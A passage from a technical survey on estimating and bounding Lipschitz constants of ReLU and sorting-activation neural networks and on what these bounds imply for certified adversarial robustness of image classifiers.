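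Networks with few inputs are easier because the obvious algorithm, which goes through all the regions, takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps for a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of n units. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that essentially nothing faster exists if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the widely believed assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that the ℓ2 constant is hard to compute in this sense even for the sums of ReLUs above, although such functions are convex and therefore easy to minimise.

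Depth can cause the same difficulty even with a single input. The function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and applying it k times in a row gives a zigzag with 2ᵏ straight pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses deep networks with one input to prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 22/21 of the true Lipschitz constant.

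A factor of 22/21 is an error of about 5%, which would hardly matter for a certificate. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, rule out much cruder approximations for ReLU networks with a single output, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of s^(1−c), for any c > 0, where s is the size of the network's description. This size grows at least in proportion to the numbers of inputs and units.

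Jordan and Dimakis's proof turns a graph problem into a network. The problem, which is among the hardest to approximate, is to find the largest set of vertices in which no two are joined by an edge. The network has one input for each vertex, where a value near 1 puts the vertex in the set and a value near −1 leaves it out. It also has one hidden unit for each vertex, which switches on only if that vertex is in the set and all its neighbours are out. Jordan and Dimakis scale the weights so that each active unit can add 1 to the size of the gradient. The network's steepest slope then equals the size of the largest set, so any good estimate of the slope would also be a good estimate of that size.

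For networks with three layers of weights, it is NP-hard to estimate the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor, however large. Froese and colleagues explain that this follows from the NP-hardness of deciding whether a two-layer network's output is ever positive. If that output is passed through one more ReLU, the new network has a Lipschitz constant of 0 when the output is never positive, because it is zero everywhere, and a constant greater than 0 otherwise. An estimate within any finite factor must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether the two-layer network's output is ever positive.

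Under these assumptions, every fast method that always returns a valid upper bound must return one that is far too high on some networks. Slower methods can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly. Jordan and Dimakis encode the slopes of a network over a bounded region as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it can take exponential time, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. They consider the method unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. *ExLipBaB* (2026) describes an exact method for piecewise linear networks, which repeatedly splits the input space while tracking upper and lower bounds on the constant.

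### Four causes of looseness in the product bound

The hardness theorems don't show which networks have loose bounds. Kuang and colleagues trace the looseness of the product bound to four features of a network and construct an example of each.

**Units that never switch on.** The pair y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y) has a product bound of a million but a true constant of 0, because the second unit is dead, meaning it never switches on. In a deeper network, whether a unit is dead can depend on all the layers before it. Kuang and colleagues describe a pair of units that together respond only when an earlier value u lies between two thresholds, and then with a slope of a million. If the earlier layers never produce such a value, the pair contributes nothing. Checking this requires knowing the range of u, and computing the range of a network's output is the NP-hard problem that Froese and colleagues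 use. Training on the loss alone doesn't remove the large weights, because the gradient through a dead unit is zero.

**Biases.** A bias shifts the point at which a unit switches on. The product bound depends only on the weights, but the biases determine whether the slopes of different units add up or cancel. Kuang and colleagues take one input, d hidden units with input weights of 1, and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Each weight matrix has a norm of √d, so the bound is d. Now let d = 100 and group the units into 50 pairs, each of the form ReLU(x − q) − ReLU(x − p). Such a pair is a ramp, which falls with a slope of −1 between p and q and is flat everywhere else. The biases set p and q:

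- If p = q in every pair, the units cancel and the function is zero everywhere. The true constant is 0.
- If all 50 ramps lie between the same p and q, their slopes add up. The true constant is 50.
- If the ramps lie in 50 separate places, the function is a descending staircase. The true constant is 1.

All three networks have the same weights and a product bound of 100.

**Rescaling between layers.** For any positive number λ, ReLU(λx) = λ·ReLU(x). Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ therefore leaves the function unchanged, but it can change the product bound a great deal. Suppose two inputs each pass through a ReLU, and both weight matrices are the identity. The bound is 1, which is exact. Rescaling the first unit with λ = 1000 turns the second matrix into diag(1000, 1), which has norm 1000. The first matrix becomes diag(0.001, 1),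 but its norm is still 1 because the second unit has not changed. The bound is now 1000, and increasing λ can make it arbitrarily large. Kuang and colleagues show that the same can be done to any ReLU network, so the looseness of the product bound is a property of the weights and not of the function they compute.

A bound that multiplies the layers' norms can be loose because one layer may stretch a direction that the next layer shrinks. For example, diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10) gives the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but each matrix has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100. Such matrices are ill-conditioned, meaning that their largest singular value is many times their smallest (here 100 times).

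Kuang and colleagues prove a theorem about this case for networks without activation functions. Suppose square matrices W₁ to W_L multiply to the identity. Then the following three statements are equivalent:

- The product bound is 1, so it is exact.
- The matrices have the lowest product bound of any that multiply to the identity.
- Each matrix has equal singular values.

The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so the bound is at least 1, and it equals 1 if every matrix is the identity. The first two statements are therefore equivalent. If the bound is 1, then ‖W_L‖·‖W_L⁻¹‖ is at most 1 for the last matrix, W_L, because the other matrices multiply to W_L⁻¹. That quantity is also the ratio of W_L's largest singular value to its smallest, which is at least 1, so all of W_L's singular values are equal. The same argument then applies to the remaining matrices. Conversely,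 a matrix with equal singular values is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and for such matrices the norm of the product equals the product of the norms.

So in a linear network, lowering the product bound as far as possible without changing the function makes the bound exact. This holds for any linear map A, since one layer can be A and the others the identity, which gives a bound of ‖A‖. The third statement doesn't hold for every A, because A may have unequal singular values. Kuang and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to penalise the product bound when training nonlinear networks, where many settings of the weights usually compute nearly the same function. The theorem gives no guarantee for nonlinear networks, and with ReLU units the lowest possible bound can still be loose, as it is for the absolute-value function.

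### How the factors compound with depth

The product bound multiplies the layers' errors along with their norms, so the gap between the bound and the true constant can grow quickly with depth. If the output of one staircase is fed into a second, and the second's output into a third, no slope exceeds 1 at any stage. The true constant is therefore at most 1, but the product bound is 100³, or one million.

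Scaman and Virmaux identify a source of looseness that can arise at every activation layer, even without special weights. Each weight matrix stretches one input direction most and maps it to a particular output direction. The product bound is exact only if, for some input, the activations map each layer's most-stretched output onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. A ReLU layer has limited ability to do this because it can only keep some coordinates and set the others to zero.

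We can calculate the size of this effect for random directions. Let u be the output direction of one layer and v the preferred input direction of the next, both random unit vectors with n coordinates. Their overlap after the ReLU layer is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ over the units that are on. This overlap is largest when only the units with positive products are on. About half of the products are positive, and in a wide layer their sum approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. If each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, each activation layer lowers the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the product bound. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the product bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or roughly 100.

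Scaman and Virmaux describe this as the most improvement one can hope for from accounting for alignment. In a realistic network, the directions in different layers are not independent, and the second-largest singular value may be close to the largest. Parseval training aims for matrices whose singular values are all equal. These matrices have no single preferred direction, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

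Their own method, SeqLip, recovers part of this loss. It splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and finds the worst combination of on and off units for each activation layer separately. Trying every combination is feasible for layers of about 20 units. For larger layers they use a greedy search, which may miss the worst combination, so the result is no longer certain to be an upper bound.

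*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tests several bounds on deep networks that approximate x² by adding up zigzags, some of which have known exact Lipschitz constants. One bound, K₄, was exact for one way of writing the zigzag as a ReLU network. For another way of writing the same function, K₄ grew linearly and all the other bounds grew exponentially.

### Semidefinite bounds

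A tighter bound needs more information about the activations. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the product bound uses only the fact that an activation's output changes by no more than its input. Any function with slopes between −1 and 1 meets that condition, but a ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1 because it never decreases.

Splitting each ReLU into a linear half and a remainder, which is called a loop transformation, can give a tighter bound than the product bound. For the function ReLU(10x) − ReLU(9x), the product bound is about 19, roughly the sum of the two weights. The split uses the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The linear halves combine exactly to 10x/2 − 9x/2 = x/2, which has a slope of 1/2. Only the remainders need a worst-case bound, and their slopes are at most 5 and 4.5, so the new bound is 1/2 + 5 + 4.5 = 10. The transformation takes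 little compute and is an intermediate step between the product bound and the semidefinite methods.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the best-known semidefinite method, LipSDP. Compare the network at two inputs. Let δᵢ be the difference in what unit i receives and Δᵢ the difference in what it puts out. A slope between 0 and 1 means that Δᵢ has the same sign as δᵢ and is no larger, which one can write as

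Δᵢδᵢ − Δᵢ² ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers tᵢ, and the smallest number ρ, for which

ρ‖δx‖² − ‖δf‖² ≥ Σ tᵢ(Δᵢδᵢ − Δᵢ²)

holds for all differences that the weights allow, where δx and δf are the differences in the network's input and output. The right-hand side is never negative, so ‖δf‖ is at most √ρ·‖δx‖, and √ρ is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Since everything in the inequality is quadratic, the condition says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the best ρ and multipliers is then a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. One particular choice of multipliers gives back the product bound, so the best choice is never worse.

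The table applies LipSDP, with a separate multiplier for each unit, to the examples above.

| Network | Product bound | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(10x) − ReLU(9x) | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| Two ReLUs, one rescaled by 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 ramps in the same place | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 ramps in separate places | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 pairs that cancel | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

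LipSDP completely removes the effect of rescaling. Dividing a unit's input and output by λ divides its term in the sum by λ², and a multiplier λ² times as large compensates. A variant with one multiplier per layer needs less computation but can't compensate this way. Kuang and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of semidefinite methods may come from removing the effect of rescaling, since choosing the best rescaling gave more than half of the improvement on a small trained digit classifier.

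The remaining errors in the table all come from the biases. Subtracting the values at two inputs cancels the bias, so it appears nowhere in the LipSDP condition. Two networks with the same weights therefore get the same bound, which has to be valid for the worst biases. For the ramps, the worst biases put them all in the same place, so the bound can't be below 50 even if the actual function is zero everywhere. The unit in the last row is dead, but with a bias of 500 it would switch on and the network would have a slope of a million in places. ReLU(10x) − ReLU(9x) equals ReLU(x) because both units switch at zero, but a bias of −9 on the second unit would leave a stretch where only the first is on, with a slope of 10. In every row, LipSDP gives the lowest value that any valid method could reach without using the biases.

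This error also compounds. Three chained staircases have a true constant of at most 1, but a semidefinite bound can't be below 50³, or 125,000. According to Kuang and colleagues, the overestimate for ReLU networks can grow by a factor proportional to the width at each layer, and so exponentially with depth. When the true constant is 0, the overestimate can't be expressed as a finite factor.

*ECLipsE* (2024) speeds up the computation by working through the network one layer at a time. As Kuang and colleagues explain it, the method chooses a new measure of length at each layer, giving some directions more weight than others, so that the difference between two inputs never grows from one layer to the next. Each layer passes on a matrix, which keeps information about direction that the product bound loses by passing on a single number. But ECLipsE starts from the same inequality as LipSDP, so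 it also ignores biases.

MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) reports that LipSDP fails to recover even this constant when MaxMin is rewritten with ReLU units, and derives new inequalities to replace the slope condition. More broadly, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds available with a polynomial-time guarantee, but it and its faster variants still scale much less well than the product bound.

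Some methods for small regions do use the biases. They track the range of values each unit can take near a given input to find which units can switch. Close enough to most inputs, no unit switches, and the local constant is the norm of one matrix. Kuang and colleagues note that these methods become uninformative over large regions, where the ranges are too wide to rule out many switches.

### From constructed networks to typical ones

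Most of the networks in these proofs were built to make a bound fail. No one would expect training to produce 50 pairs of units that cancel exactly. A hardness theorem only shows that some difficult networks exist, and those may look nothing like a trained classifier.

Random networks give some idea of what is typical before training. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) study networks with zero biases and Gaussian weights, scaled as in a common initialisation method. They prove that if the layers are wide enough, the true ℓ2 constant is very likely to be within a fixed factor of √(d·ln(eL)), where d is the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of 1.8, but it raises the product bound by a factor of about 11,600, because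 each added weight matrix, if large and square, has a norm of about 2√2, or 2.8. With random biases the true constant might grow faster, but Dirksen and colleagues show that for common bias distributions it grows no faster than about the square root of the depth.

The product bound is therefore very loose in wide, deep networks at the start of training, even though nobody chose the weights to make it loose. These theorems don't cover trained networks, because training changes the weights and makes those in different layers depend on each other. The classification loss is the same for all weights that compute the same function, so it doesn't directly favor weights with a tight bound. Adding a penalty on the product bound does favor them, and the theorem for linear networks suggests that the gap may then shrink.

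## Proofs of what classifiers a bound admits or excludes

Limiting a loose bound during training can exclude the classifiers that the limit was meant to favour. How much a limit excludes depends on the bound, the activation function and the distance. Some proofs show that a limit excludes such classifiers, and others show that it admits them.

### The ideal Lipschitz classifier

A limit on the true Lipschitz constant still allows very robust classifiers. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha prove this for any two-class dataset whose differently labelled points lie more than a distance c apart. Their classifier assigns the class by the sign of a single score. The score forms a cone around each positive data point, falling from 1 at the point to 0 at distance c/2, at a rate of 2/c per unit of distance. Each negative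 data point has the same cone upside down, and the score is 0 outside all the cones.

Cones of opposite sign can't overlap, because their centres are more than c apart, so the Lipschitz constant L of the whole function is 2/c. A single score can't change sign before it reaches zero, so the certificate is |f(x)|/L, which is 1 ÷ (2/c), or c/2, at every data point. If two points of different classes are only just over c apart, no classifier can guarantee much more for both, because the decision boundary must pass between them and will be within about c/2 of one of them.

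Huster and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class. The distance is at least 4.58 for 95% of the images, so some classifier with a small Lipschitz constant certifies all of those images at a radius of 2.29. This is about sixteen times the radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) use to certify CIFAR-10 networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and describe as a common choice.

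However, the ideal classifier memorises its data. A new image more than c/2 from every stored image gets a score of 0, which is no prediction. Huster and colleagues warn that the function is likely to generalise poorly, and that its existence does not show how easily a network could learn a better one. The 2.29 is therefore a limit set by the spacing of the data, and it does not predict what training can achieve.

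### The cost of the product bound on |x|

A network has to represent a robust function with weights that also pass the surrogate test, and under the product bound this can fail for a very simple function. The absolute value |x| has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The obvious way to write it with ReLU units is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (1, 1). Each set has length √2, so the product bound is 2.

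No cleverer choice of weights helps. Any ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and one output computes

f(x) = a + Σ vₖ · ReLU(wₖx + bₖ).

When x increases past the point where unit k switches, the slope of f changes by vₖ|wₖ|, whether the unit is switching on or off. To compute |x|, the slope has to go from −1 on the far left to 1 on the far right, so these changes must sum to 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

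2 = Σ vₖ|wₖ| ≤ ‖v‖₂ · ‖w‖₂,

and the right-hand side is the product bound. It is therefore at least 2 for every such network, however many units it has.

The same argument covers approximations. Suppose f stays within e of |x| between −1 and 1. Then its average slope is at most −(1 − 2e) on the left half and at least 1 − 2e on the right half, so the slope changes must sum to at least 2 − 4e. If the product bound is at most 1, e must be at least 1/4. The function |x|/2 + 1/4 has exactly that error. Even the constant 1/2 has an error of only 1/2.

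The lost slope reduces the certified radius. An example has three data points at −1, 0 and 1, where the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to the other. The score |x| − 1/2 puts the boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2, so every point has a robust radius of 1/2. The true constant of 1 certifies this full radius, but the product bound of 2 certifies only 1/4. Changing the score function can't increase the radius certified by the product bound. To certify all three points at radius r with a product bound of B, the score must be at least rB at the outer points and at most −rB in the middle. The slope changes then sum to at least 4rB, but their sum can't exceed B, so r is at most 1/4.

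More alternations make the loss worse. With ten points in a row, spaced 1 apart and alternating between the classes, the slope has to reverse eight times. The largest radius the product bound can certify for all ten is 1/32, although the ideal radius is still 1/2.

### Deeper networks

For the ℓ∞ distance, Huster and colleagues prove a limit that holds at every depth. The ℓ∞ norm of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. They define the intrinsic variability of a function of one variable as its total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls) plus its absolute values at the two extremes. For the slope of |x|, this is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. They prove that if a ReLU network has an ℓ∞ product bound of k, the intrinsic variability of its slope is at most 2k along any straight line through its input space on which no coordinate changes faster than the position along the line.

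The proof bounds the intrinsic variability of the units layer by layer. Along the line, each input coordinate has a constant slope between -1 and 1, so its intrinsic variability is at most 2. The variability of a weighted sum of units is at most the sum of their variabilities, weighted by the absolute values of the weights. A weight matrix can therefore multiply the largest variability by at most its largest row sum of absolute values, and a ReLU never increases a unit's variability.

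A network that computes |x| needs an ℓ∞ product bound of at least 2, even if it has a hundred layers. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and m corners needs a bound of at least m + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The function sin(x) also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a network that follows it closely needs a bound that grows by about 2 with each wave.

#### An error in the extension to ℓ2

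Huster and colleagues extend the limit to ℓ2 in one sentence, arguing that ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞. The inequality fails for the column (1, 1), whose ℓ2 norm is √2 and ℓ∞ norm is 1. It is also in the wrong direction, because extending the limit to ℓ2 would require small spectral norms to imply small row sums. The single row (1, 1) is a counterexample to that, with a spectral norm of √2 and a row sum of 2.

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, give the correct relation for a matrix with m rows and n columns, which is ‖W‖₂ ≤ √m·‖W‖∞ and ‖W‖∞ ≤ √n·‖W‖₂. This correction weakens the ℓ2 version of the limit by a factor of √n at each layer. For a network with one hidden layer of four or more units, the corrected limit no longer rules out |x| at a product bound of 1, although the Cauchy–Schwarz argument does.

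In ℓ2, a separate theorem by Anil and colleagues covers deeper networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations act on each unit separately, never decrease and have slopes of at most 1. If such a network has a single output and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. During backpropagation from the output to the input, no weight matrix can lengthen the gradient, and every ReLU that is off sets one of its components to zero. The gradient at the input can therefore have length 1 only if no step shortens it. This requires every unit that affects the output to be on, which makes the network linear.

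No network of this kind computes |x| exactly, because |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and isn't linear. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't quantify how closely a deep network could approximate it. The minimum error of 1/4 applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

#### Bounding two layers together

A tighter bound admits more functions at the same limit. For networks with one hidden layer, Huster and colleagues also study a bound that, like SeqLip, takes the worst combination of on and off units. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), these combinations give slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is 1, which is exact. When they trained a digit classifier with a penalty on a computable relaxation of this bound, the network's slope along one line varied more than the same limit on the ℓ∞ product bound would have allowed.

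Like LipSDP, this bound ignores biases. It gives a maximum slope of 2 for ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), but the slope never exceeds 1 because the two units are never active at the same time. Huster and colleagues show that the bound can become arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

### Activations that sort

Without a limit on their weight norms, ReLU networks can represent every piecewise linear function. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) cites a proof that a depth of ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ is enough for d inputs. The difficulty with |x| therefore comes from combining ReLU units with constrained weights, and changing the activation is one way to remove it.

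Anil and colleagues introduced GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is the MaxMin activation. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the gradient's norm during backpropagation. To compute |x|, a network can sort the pair (x, −x) and output the larger value. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) note in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* that this is exact with an ℓ∞ product bound of 1. For ℓ2, the weights need a small change because the column (1, −1) has norm √2. Sorting (x/√2, −x/√2) and dividing the larger value minus the smaller by √2 gives |x| with a spectral norm of 1 in both layers.

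Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks can approximate any function with a single output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof rests on a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. It requires a family of 1-Lipschitz functions to have two properties:

- For any two inputs, and any two values no further apart than the inputs are, some function in the family takes those values at those inputs.
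- The larger of any two functions in the family, and the smaller, also belong to the family.

A single linear layer is enough for the first property. The second follows from placing two networks side by side, giving them the same input, sorting their two outputs and keeping the required one.

Placing networks side by side stacks their first weight matrices on top of each other. The largest row sum doesn't change, but the spectral norm can grow from 1 to √2. The theorem therefore requires row sums of at most 1 in every layer after the first. It still covers ℓ2 perturbations of the input if every row of the first matrix has length at most 1. It doesn't cover networks whose matrices all have spectral norms of at most 1, which Parseval training aims for. Anil and colleagues left that case open, though they had found no 1-Lipschitz function that such MaxMin networks failed to approximate in practice.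 Brau and colleagues still say that transferring the result to ℓ2 is not immediate.

Experiments with spectral norm constraints show how much the activation matters. Anil and colleagues chose pairs of probability distributions on which a 1-Lipschitz function's average scores can differ by at most 1. A cone-shaped function achieves that maximum. With 128 inputs, ReLU networks reached 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven, while MaxMin networks reached 0.87 and 0.95. Networks that sorted each whole layer reached 1.00. With 512 inputs, seven-layer ReLU networks reached only 0.49. Some of the shortfall may come from the optimiser failing to find the best weights, rather than from limits on what the networks can represent.

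The approximation theorem also sets no limit on the size of the network. González-Sanz and colleagues calculate how large a MaxMin network has to be when its hidden layers have row sums of at most 1. For functions of q inputs with bounded values and slope but no other restrictions, the number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows like ε^(−q). Halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by 2^q, which is about a thousand for ten inputs and far beyond any computer for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Smoother functions need fewer parameters. These rates are close to the best possible for the hardest functions in each class, but a useful image classifier may be much easier to approximate.

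### Residual layers with ReLU

Another solution keeps the ReLU and changes the layer around it. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

x ↦ x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂².

Bounding the two terms separately gives a Lipschitz constant of up to 1 + 2 = 3. The actual constant is at most 1, because the same matrix appears on both sides of the ReLU. While no unit switches on or off, the layer multiplies its input by I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − τ‖W‖₂² and 1, where the limit on τ ensures that the lower bound is at least −1.

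A layer of this kind can also sort two values. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), τ = 2 and no bias, it adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to x₁ and subtracts the same amount from x₂, which puts the larger value first. Residual ReLU networks can therefore do everything the argument for MaxMin requires.

Murari and colleagues prove two approximation theorems for functions with one output. In the first, the network's width and depth can grow without limit, and the linear map from the input to the first residual layer has no norm constraint. The theorem only requires the finished network to be 1-Lipschitz, which the network's weights don't guarantee. In practice, designers give the linear map a norm of 1, and Murari and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover this case. Brau and colleagues cite the first theorem when they describe residual connections as sufficient for expressive power.

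The networks in their second theorem have explicit constraints on every layer and need a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. The proof uses the fact that every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slopes of at most 1. The network passes the whole input unchanged from layer to layer, computes one linear function at a time, and compares each one with the results so far, which it keeps in the three extra positions. For a CIFAR-10 image the width would be 3,075, but the depth still grows with the number of linear pieces.

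One output is enough to separate two classes, but a ten-class classifier usually has ten outputs. Anil and colleagues extend their result to several outputs when both inputs and outputs use the ℓ∞ distance. Murari and colleagues can approximate functions with several outputs in ℓ2, but the approximating networks may not be 1-Lipschitz. According to Brau and colleagues, the general case is unknown.

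### Replacing a local constant with a global one

A network's local Lipschitz constants can certify a larger radius than its global constant. However, Leino and colleagues prove that relying on a global constant need not lower certified accuracy on a given dataset. If a network's local constants certify every point in a finite set at a radius ε, then there is another function that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies all of them at the same radius.

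The proof first shows that points in the set with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie within ε of both, and the network would have to give it two different predictions. The new function divides the input space into cells, one for each data point, containing the inputs closer to that point than to any other. The faces between cells of different classes form the decision boundary, and an input's score is its distance from that boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. This score has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its local and global constants are the same. Every data point is more than ε from the boundary, and its score certifies the full distance.

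For the three points at −1, 0 and 1, the construction gives |x| − 1/2. The true global constant certifies the ideal radius of 1/2, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer can certify only half of that with its product bound. Leino and colleagues note that a loose estimate of the global constant may fail even when the true constant would suffice, and that training may not find the function. Like the cones of Huster and colleagues, the function is built from a finite set of points, so the construction does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

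### Limits that remain

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, argues that piecewise linearity limits how tight the leading certification methods can be. To compensate, piecewise linear networks need more capacity than they already need to learn a robust boundary.

The graph of distance from a point in the plane is a cone with circular contours. A piecewise linear function cannot match it exactly because its contours are made of straight segments. A pyramid with four faces of slope 1 matches the cone along four directions but reaches only 71% of the cone's height midway between them. With eight faces it reaches 92%. In d dimensions, a pyramid with two faces per dimension can fall short by a factor of √d, which is 28 for an image of a digit with 784 pixels. A certificate based on the pyramid's score falls short by the same factor.

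MaxMin and residual ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, and they can approximate the cone as closely as desired if they are large enough. Leino's objection is therefore about the size they need. He expects that making networks larger could harm their robustness on new data, and suggests developing smooth activation functions instead.

For ℓ∞, one limit on the certified radius holds however large the network is. Zhang and colleagues consider all networks whose weight matrices have row sums of at most 1 and whose activations act on each unit separately with slopes of at most 1. These include networks that use |x| as the activation, which can handle the example that ReLU networks can't. Zhang and colleagues prove that no network of this kind can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on all the data for the logical OR of d inputs, which is 0 if every input is 0 and 1 otherwise. A 1-Lipschitz classifier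 with a radius of 1/2 does exist, because any two different inputs of zeros and ones are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart.

The proof for OR compares the all-zero input with each of the d inputs that contain a single 1. Across these d comparisons, the changes in a first-layer unit's value sum to at most 1, because its weights sum to at most 1. Activations can't increase the changes, and later layers only combine them with weights that also sum to at most 1, so the same limit holds for each output score. The lead of one class over the other is a difference of two scores, so its changes sum to at most 2, or an average of at most 2/d per comparison. To classify every input with a margin of M, the lead has to change by at least 2M in each comparison, so M is at most 1/d. The ℓ∞ certificate is half the margin, so it is at most 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for d = 784.

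Zhang and colleagues prove similar limits for approximating the largest of d numbers, or the k-th largest. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, any network of this kind has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) on some input, while a constant output of 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2 on every input.

Sorting avoids the obstacle because it compares units with each other, but MaxMin compares only two at a time. Zhang and colleagues show that a MaxMin network with at most log₂ d layers is wrong by at least 1/4 somewhere. For 784 inputs, this applies to networks of any width with up to nine layers, and earlier experiments had used no more than four. A MaxMin network needs depth proportional to d to represent every logical function of d inputs. A network whose units compute ‖x − w‖∞ + b, an ℓ∞ distance plus a bias, needs only two layers for any of these tasks.

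### Robustness without a small global constant

All these results concern which robust classifiers are possible when the Lipschitz constant is limited. Liang and Huang question whether robustness requires such a limit. They assume that points of different classes are more than 2ε apart, which they argue is reasonable whenever ε is small enough that people would give the perturbed image the same label. They then prove that a network can classify every input correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. The result holds for almost any nonlinear activation function.

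A network with one input shows how this is possible:

f(x) = ReLU(Kx + 1) − ReLU(Kx − 1) − 1.

The score is −1 to the left of −1/K and 1 to the right of 1/K, and it rises with slope K in between. One class consists of the point −1 and the other of the point 1. The boundary is at 0, so both points have a robust radius of 1 whatever K is. With K = 1000, the global Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of 0.001. But the score is flat within 0.999 of each point, so the local Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of 0.999.

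A small global constant together with a large enough margin is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. According to Liang and Huang, the usual argument against large layer norms is that they give the network a large global constant, which makes it steep near the data, so small perturbations can change its predictions. But layers can cancel each other, which can keep the global constant small despite large norms, and a network with a large global constant can be steep only away from the data, as it is here.

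This is compatible with the theorem of Leino and colleagues. The function f(x) = x makes the same predictions as the steep network at −1 and 1, and its global constant of 1 certifies the full radius of 1 at both points. A limit on the constant can rule out the steep network but still allow f, which is just as robust at those points.

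## Measurements of the gap in trained networks

The true Lipschitz constant of a large trained network takes too long to compute, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the product bound as the upper bound and the steepest slope near the data as the lower bound. This lower bound is valid because the constant is at least as large as the slope at any point.

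Dividing the product bound by a measured slope tends to overstate how loose the bound is, and dividing it by a tighter valid bound tends to understate this, because the true constant may lie between the measured slope and the tighter bound.

### Three ratios for one small network

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between the computed certificate and the smallest known adversarial perturbation into three parts, following the chain of inequalities that connects them. They trained a digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, once in the ordinary way and once on the computed bound. They found the perturbations with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

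| Ratio | Ordinary network | Network trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound to global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant to local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Smallest perturbation found to the radius that the local constant gives | 1.82 | 1.15 |
| Product of the three | 82 | 1.7 |

The total for the ordinary network agrees with the median distances. The median certified radius was 0.012, which covers a change of one brightness step out of 255 in each of nine pixels. DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.97, about 81 times as long. Most of this gap came from the computed bound. Based on these ratios, the exact global constant would have made the certificates about 40 times as large, and exact local constants would have added only another 13%.

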